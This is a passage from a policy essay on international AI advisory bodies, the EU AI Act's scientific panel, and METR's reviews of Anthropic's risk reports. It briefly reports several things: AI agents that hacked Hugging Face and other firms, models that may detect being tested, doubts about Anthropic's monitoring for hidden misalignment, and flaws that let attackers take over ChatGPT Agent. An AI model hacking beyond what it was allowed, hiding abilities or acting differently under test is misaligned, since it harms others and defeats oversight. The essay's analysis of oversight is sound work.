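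The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and helps national authorities when they ask. Its most distinctive power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the Act. The panel can send one without waiting for a request if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
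- A model meets the conditions for classification as one with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer.

The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons and give a contact point for the developer. The Commission may then ask the developer for information, evaluate the model, or classify it as one with systemic risk. To evaluate the model, the Commission can request access through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint panel members to do the work. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can also fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

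The panel can't do any of this itself. If it needs information from a developer, it must give the Commission a substantiated request, and the Commission decides whether to pass it on. An alert is legally only advice and does not oblige the Commission to open an investigation. But the Commission has the power to enforce that advice, much as the EU officials who received Venice Commission opinions on Poland could take the country to court. The AI Act makes this link to an enforcer part of the panel's design.

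This procedure covers models and their developers, not governments, so the panel can't use an alert to tell a member state that its AI law is badly drafted. The record is also very short, because the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The convention covers AI used by public authorities. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or address the risks in some other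 way. The convention does not cover national defence.

Its follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, consists of representatives who speak for the governments of the states that have joined, so it is not an advisory body in the sense used for the Venice Commission. It may discuss how states interpret and apply the treaty, make specific recommendations, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes between states.

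Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. This duty resembles GRECO's, but lacks the evaluation visits and published grades that give GRECO's reports much of their value. The convention has no procedure for individual complaints to the Conference. Instead, each state must set up or designate its own independent oversight body.

A Council of Europe state can already ask the Venice Commission for a detailed opinion on an AI bill that affects elections or basic rights. A UN special rapporteur can write to the government about the same bill without an invitation.

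| Body | Who chooses the members | Who can ask for work | Can it take up a named case? | May it recommend action? | What can it see? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | The panel plans its own briefs; states may propose tasks | It has no procedure for this | No | Existing research | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | The governments that support it | Only as part of a survey of research | No | Published research and what developers volunteer | Nobody |
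| Network of institutes | Each government chooses its institute | The members | Yes, a model that members agree to test | Mainly on testing methods | Open models, and closed ones by agreement | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The AI Office and national authorities; the panel can send alerts unasked | Yes, a general-purpose model | Yes, through advice and alerts | Company information, if the Commission agrees to request it | Nobody has to act, but the Commission may |
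| Council of Europe Conference | The governments that join | The same governments | It may discuss how a state applies the treaty | Yes | Mainly the states' own reports | States must report, but need not follow recommendations |

### Have governments changed any decisions?

The UN panel's report has received high-level attention, but this doesn't show that any government has changed its policy. When the report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres urged all leaders to use its evidence "to act together, and without delay", according to the United Nations (2026). Guterres heads the organisation that hosts the panel, and his appeal would have been much the same whether or not any government was about to change its policy. The panel also presented its findings to governments in Geneva, which shows only that officials had the chance to hear them.

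No government appears to have changed a law or policy because of the report. This is weak evidence against the panel, since only five months have passed and the report was preliminary. The Venice Commission's advice sometimes took years to become law. A more serious problem is that the panel doesn't ask for specific changes, so even if a government acted on its findings, the influence might be hard to detect.

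The International AI Safety Report has had longer to influence governments, and the UN panel's use of it shows that it can influence the debate by shaping the terms in which other experts describe a problem. It is much harder to establish whether the report has changed any minister's decisions, particularly because the same scientists also advise governments in other ways.

The best documented effects are on companies and come from testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under some conditions an attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The institute's testing probably led to the fix, because the company didn't know about the flaws until outsiders found them.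 But the repair cost little and was in OpenAI's own interest, so it is weak evidence of whether a developer would delay a profitable model on an institute's advice.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed published opinions on a single developer have come from outside these bodies. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic has no legal duty to accept METR's conclusions. The arrangement raises familiar questions about who requests an opinion, what the experts can see and who controls publication, although METR is not an international body and Anthropic is not a state.

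In May 2026 METR published its review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate, and expected Anthropic to update the report. METR also published an updated review alongside the original review, which covers the report as first received. Anthropic therefore seems to have revised the report after outside criticism, changing how it justified a decision but not the decision itself.

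Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discussed misalignment at length, meaning cases where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

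METR published its opinion on this argument on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

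*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but METR's reason for agreeing that risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If the models were safe mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

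For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it described its work as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, whereas governments cannot veto a Venice Commission opinion. Anthropic used neither power, and METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments.

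Anthropic had by then agreed to much wider access for later work. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as its own risk assessment team, and would have company hardware and office space, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, but kept the right to remove confidential information.

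Two reports followed on 5 November. In one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This challenge was more specific than a general complaint about weak evidence because it concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

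The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Better access let METR examine the company more closely, but readers were less able to check how it reached its conclusions.

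A British parliamentary committee soon ran into this limit. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. But she refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information because it could help other developers move faster, and she accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

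## Which of these features could an international AI safety body copy?

Secrecy stopped the British committee from checking METR's conclusions, but it would matter much less for outside experts reviewing an AI law. A government can hand over its whole bill, and a lawyer doesn't need a company's help to see that a clause is vague. An international body could therefore review AI legislation much as the Venice Commission reviews election codes. Reviewing a model would be harder, because the developer holds most of the evidence and may release the model before an outside panel finishes.

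| Feature | How well it transfers | What an AI body would have to change or do without |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from many institutions | Easy to copy | Parliaments, regulators and courts could ask, as well as ministries |
| Recorded follow-up | Easy to copy | It needs staff and money for years after each opinion |
| Specific recommendations | Easy to copy for laws, possible with changes for models | Experts have few agreed technical limits to cite |
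| Publication | Easy to copy for laws, possible with changes for models | Someone other than the developer should decide what to redact |
| Advice before adoption | Possible with changes | Governments must delay the vote, and developers must share models before release |
| Visits and dialogue | Possible with changes | Experts need to run their own tests as well as hold meetings |
| Independent membership | Possible with changes | Many specialists have worked for developers or taken money from their backers |
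| Use by a body with money or legal power | Depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks | The EU and a few US states are partial exceptions |

Unfortunately, only the feature in the last row, an institution that acts on the opinions, has strong evidence behind it. An AI body that copied the Venice Commission's whole procedure but lacked such an institution should expect results closer to Mexico's than to Latvia's.

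### What is different about AI

Governments write constitutions and election codes, so the state that receives an opinion can usually carry it out. But companies make most of the decisions about advanced AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91 percent of the notable models of 2025 came from the private sector. Advice to a government therefore changes what a developer does only if the government adopts a rule and the company obeys it. If governments adopted half of the recommendations as rules and companies obeyed half of those rules, only a quarter of the recommendations would change what developers do.

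The United States and China also dominate the field. American institutions produced 59 of those notable models and Chinese institutions 35, together 88 percent of the total, while the rest of the world produced 13. An advisory body could have a high uptake rate among the other states and still barely affect how anyone trains frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

An international AI safety body would also have few established standards to cite. The Venice Commission can often tell a government that a European court has already condemned a practice. For AI, by contrast, the UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across countries, and companies that hold back a model for exceeding a risk threshold have set that threshold themselves. More standards exist where AI affects courts or elections. PACE wanted the Council of Europe's AI convention to define "the rule of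 law" using standards that the European Court of Human Rights and the Venice Commission had already developed. But no court has said how likely a catastrophe must be before a regulator should block a model.

Any standard could also go out of date quickly. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times, a 32-fold increase, in the 18 months a bill might take from first draft to entry into force. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests setting general goals and keeping the methods for checking them flexible. Legislators could do the same by putting duties in the act and technical thresholds in a schedule that the regulator can revise.

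The last difference is who controls the evidence. ODIHR assigns its observers to polling stations on unannounced routes. According to the UN panel, government experts who assess AI mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models may also detect when they are being tested. A body that reviewed models would need to choose its own tests. It would also need someone independent, perhaps a judge with security clearance, to settle disputes over redactions, because a developer has an interest in calling embarrassing findings confidential.

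### What could take the place of EU membership?

No one can offer states an incentive as large as EU membership for passing a good AI law. The available incentives are smaller, and most put pressure on companies rather than governments.

Access to a large market is probably the most powerful of these features. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before entering markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He had launched the Paris Call, a declaration, two weeks earlier. Market access matters more than fines, as an invented example shows. A developer earns €40 billion a year, including €10 billion in the EU. The largest fine for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of turnover,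 or €1.2 billion. If an adverse expert opinion makes the maximum fine 10 percentage points more likely, the developer's expected loss rises by €120 million. If it makes a year's exclusion from the EU market 10 percentage points more likely, the expected loss rises by €1 billion. If fixing the problem would cost €300 million, the developer would do it to avoid exclusion but not to avoid the fine.

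The European Commission has been able to impose both penalties since August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). An international body could use this power indirectly by sending its findings to the EU's scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed on 1 June (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The panel could then include those findings in a qualified alert. Under the AI Act's preamble, alerts should "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but the Commission doesn't have to act on them.

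The first big test of these powers may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission could open investigations of the two companies as early as that month, over AI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. Both developers had disclosed the incidents, so the Commission didn't need an expert panel to discover them, but it may need experts to judge whether the companies' containment was adequate. An expert opinion can't give the Commission a power that the AI Act doesn't contain, however, and the Act's reach is disputed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far it extends, and that some argue its exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

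Regulators, developers and auditors in three American states could also use an international body's guidance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will make large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade news site. The state's regulators could use the body's definitions of different types of incident. California's SB 53 already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. It also makes developers describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, which could include the body's guidelines. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the body could write the criteria that auditors will need.

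These links would be weaker than the one in Brussels, because the New York and California laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do. A federal statute could also extend such links to the whole country or replace the clauses they rely on, depending on its wording. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a publication with the same title, describes the plan as a "reverse federalism" that would codify state laws, including these three.

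Countries with small markets could set safety conditions when they buy AI models. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the November summit that the ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". Financial regulators already impose similar conditions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance in 2026 requiring banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A regulator could accept an international body's evaluation instead, so that each bank would not have to commission its own. One small country's contracts may not be worth much to a frontier developer, so governments would need to agree on common terms.

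Insurers could act on assessments of AI developers as banks act on the FATF's lists. If they charged more to cover a developer with a poor assessment, or refused to cover it, the developer would lose money without any government action. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that insurers, investors and others pay for public analysis of how good the audits and auditors are, which would help them tell a serious assessment from a lenient one. But insurers set prices from past losses, and no one has a record of losses from a catastrophe caused by AI. A rich developer could also do without insurance unless the law required it. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms than for the worst ones.

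Export licences give a few governments a lot of power over others. The UN panel names ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and Nvidia in the United States as dominant suppliers at different steps in making advanced AI chips. Their home governments could make a licence depend on whether the buyer's country has responded to an expert opinion on its AI law. This comes closest to conditionality on states, but it couldn't be used against the governments that grant the licences. It would also make the experts seem to serve American trade policy, which would give other governments less reason to trust their advice.

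The easiest substitute is a law that requires the government to give a reasoned reply. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament each year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a response. A country could require the same response to an international AI body's opinions. Ministers could still reject the advice, but they would have to give public reasons that opponents and courts could examine. The duty would do little in a country where nobody can safely criticise the government.

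### A worked example: a draft frontier-AI law

The UN panel couldn't review national laws, because its mandate forbids prescriptive reports. The Venice Commission could, if government AI institutes lent it technical experts, much as it already writes joint opinions with ODIHR. Reviewing a draft law in eight weeks would be slightly faster than the Commission's usual pace.

| Date | Step | What goes on record |
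|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The ministry submits the bill and promises to hold no vote before 9 June | The full text, and a list of changes the ministry already plans |
| 8 March | The president appoints three lawyers and two technical experts as rapporteurs | Their names, employers and financial interests |
| 15 March | The rapporteurs list the bill's main problems before they meet anyone | A dated copy, which an outside archive keeps sealed |
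| 16 March to 9 April | They meet officials, opposition parties, developers, researchers and campaigners | Everyone they met, and all written submissions |
| 12 April | The ministry receives the draft opinion and has a week to correct errors | The draft and the corrections, for release after the final vote |
| 26 April | The members adopt the opinion and publish it in the national language | Numbered recommendations |
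| 26 May | The minister answers each recommendation in parliament | Acceptance, partial acceptance or rejection, with reasons |
| 9 June | Parliament may begin voting | Every amendment, with its date and sponsor |
| 6 and 24 months after the law takes effect | Outside researchers check the law and how officials apply it | A grade for each recommendation, and the evidence for it |

Imagine that the bill creates a safety institute but obliges no developer to cooperate with it. This is a realistic fault. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 23 provisions that set up institutes, testing programmes and the like without imposing a mechanism on anyone. The bill also tells developers to report serious incidents "promptly", applies only to models above a fixed amount of computing power, and lets each developer choose its own auditor. The published recommendations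 might look like this:

| Recommendation | Purpose | Fully implemented if |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers give the institute access before release | Stop them from selecting the evidence | The law creates the duty and a penalty for refusing |
| Set a deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents | Let the regulator warn others in time | The clock starts when the developer learns of the incident |
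| Move the computing threshold to a schedule | Keep the law up to date | The regulator reviews it every six months and publishes reasons |
| Let the regulator assign auditors | Prevent developers from choosing lenient ones | Developers have no veto over the choice |

Stating the purpose makes cosmetic compliance easier to spot. If parliament allowed 15 days for incident reports, as California does, the researchers would record partial implementation. If it adopted the 72-hour limit but let developers decide what counts as serious, the researchers could give the change a lower grade for failing to serve its purpose.

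The minister's promise to reply would be only a political commitment unless national law made it binding. If the minister missed the deadline, the Commission would publish that fact and parliament could question the minister. The government could ask for a shorter timetable in an emergency but would have to explain the urgency.

The archive would help researchers separate influence from coincidence. A change already on the ministry's 1 March list would not count as an effect of the opinion. If the ministry fixed a problem after talking to the rapporteurs but before 26 April, the sealed list would show that the rapporteurs had already identified it, which would be some evidence of private influence. The file should also record other possible causes, such as a court ruling, a trade negotiation or a serious AI accident in the same months.

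These records would still not show what parliament would have done without the advice. A lottery could show this if more governments applied than the Commission could serve. The rapporteurs would write a sealed list of the problems in every eligible bill, and the Commission would then draw lots to decide which bills received a full opinion. Researchers would later count how many of the listed problems each parliament had fixed. If parliaments fixed 50 percent of them in the bills with opinions and 30 percent in the others, the opinions would have raised the rate by an estimated 20 percentage points. The Commission should warn a government at once about any dangerous flaw and leave that flaw out of the comparison.

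The number of problems needed in each group to detect such a difference four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent threshold, is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, n is about 90 problems in each group. But problems in the same bill are not independent, since a cooperative parliament may fix most of them. If each bill has ten listed problems and the correlation between them is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 252, or roughly 25 bills in each group and 50 in all. The Commission would need several years to collect that many AI bills, and it might never have enough applicants for a lottery. It could reach the number sooner by including bills on other subjects, but the result would then be less informative about AI.

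### Proposals for stronger institutions

Most published proposals for international AI institutions would have them do much more than issue opinions. Creating such institutions was already a popular idea in 2023, when Maas and Villalobos reviewed a wide range of suggested models in *International AI Institutions*. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) warned that no existing institution could be "copy-pasted" and advised the UN to build norms and consensus instead of trying to regulate the technology.

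Many proposals borrow from nuclear weapons control, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes national regulation, an International AI Agency, an agreement on secure chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. He accepts that states won't adopt all this at once and recommends smaller steps first. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty requiring developers to have outside audits above a certain amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would probably have to recognise each other's test results, and the existing network could start on this without a treaty.

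One recurring difficulty is that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to their reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review. Another is verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the main international proposals depend on verification tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

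Company leaders have also called for an international body. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", Semafor reported in *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, while outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. A company may sincerely want such a body, but its support commits it to little until governments agree on the body's powers.

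Governments have so far agreed on less. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results. An advisory body could use all of this, but the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

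At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted it in place by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. In July, China hosted the founding of a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed the agreement creating it, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

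Before the UN created its scientific panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested reports twice a year, extra reports when needed, and the early release of drafts. It also proposed a political council that could add dissenting footnotes and change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote. The footnotes are a good idea because they would show which governments objected and why. The power to change the wording is riskier. Governments can comment on a draft Venice Commission opinion but can't rewrite it, which is much of the reason the EU can rely on the final opinion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes regular reviews of safety standards and a shared set of testing tools for national regulators, which would make outdated rules less of a problem.

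### Would an advisory body do harm?

Ministers could use an opinion to defend a weak bill by quoting the polite paragraphs and ignoring the rest, as some governments have tried to do with the Venice Commission's opinions. Companies could use a favourable review of one model in the same way. Publishing each opinion, setting a deadline for replies and stating the purpose of each recommendation would make this harder. The experts should also refuse to review selected clauses when the main danger lies elsewhere in the bill. But they can't stop a government from going to a friendlier panel. Elections attracted lenient observers once strict ones became a threat, and rival AI review bodies could develop in the same way.

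Critics may also fear that advice will delay binding rules, since a minister can always say that the experts have not finished. Fixed deadlines reduce this risk. In the worked example, the government must wait 100 days from submission before voting, and an urgent procedure could shorten the wait. A larger worry is that governments will create an advisory body so that they can say they have acted. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. An advisory body could also help bring about binding rules by supplying the precise wording and experienced experts they need. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis. A body that had already reviewed a dozen national laws would at least have some tested wording ready for governments to use.

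The objection that advice fails against the most powerful states is harder to answer. Neither the United States nor China cooperates much with UN rapporteurs, and neither is likely to rewrite its AI policy because an international panel recommends it. The Brussels Times reported that in September 2026 President Donald Trump convened several top executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Advice may still reach American companies through the EU market, foreign buyers and US state laws, and it could help members of Congress who already want stricter rules. These routes are less available in China, although Chinese developers that sell abroad would also face foreign rules.

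Market access also gives European or Barbadian buyers little influence over a model that has not been offered to them, which is a particular problem for safety. A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.

### The case for binding powers

The record of the older bodies supports the case for an institution that can give orders. Judith Kelley found that persuasion on minority rights seldom brought full compliance unless membership depended on compliance. Waiting is also more dangerous with AI. A country can repair a bad judicial law after eleven years, as Hungary did with its judges' council, though the delay does harm. It may not get that chance after a catastrophe caused by AI.

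Competition between AI companies strengthens the argument. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. If so, they are already persuaded and need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, which a non-binding opinion can't give them. A shared limit on frontier training would be what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called a deep treaty, which they expected to need stronger enforcement.

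Still, a treaty can't bind the United States or China without their consent, and governments that won't follow advice may also refuse to accept orders. An international agency with the power to stop a training run would need safeguards against political misuse, since some governments have used the FATF's much milder rules as an excuse to restrict charities. The agency would also need independent experts to decide whether a model was dangerous, which means much of the work of building a good advisory body would still be useful.

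States could make some duties binding without creating a world regulator, starting with the duties they can already check. A treaty could require developers to report serious incidents and give accredited institutes access to models before release. Victims often notice an incident even when the developer doesn't report it, and an institute knows whether it has received access. Binding limits on training would have to wait until verification tools improve or governments trust each other enough to let inspectors into their data centres.
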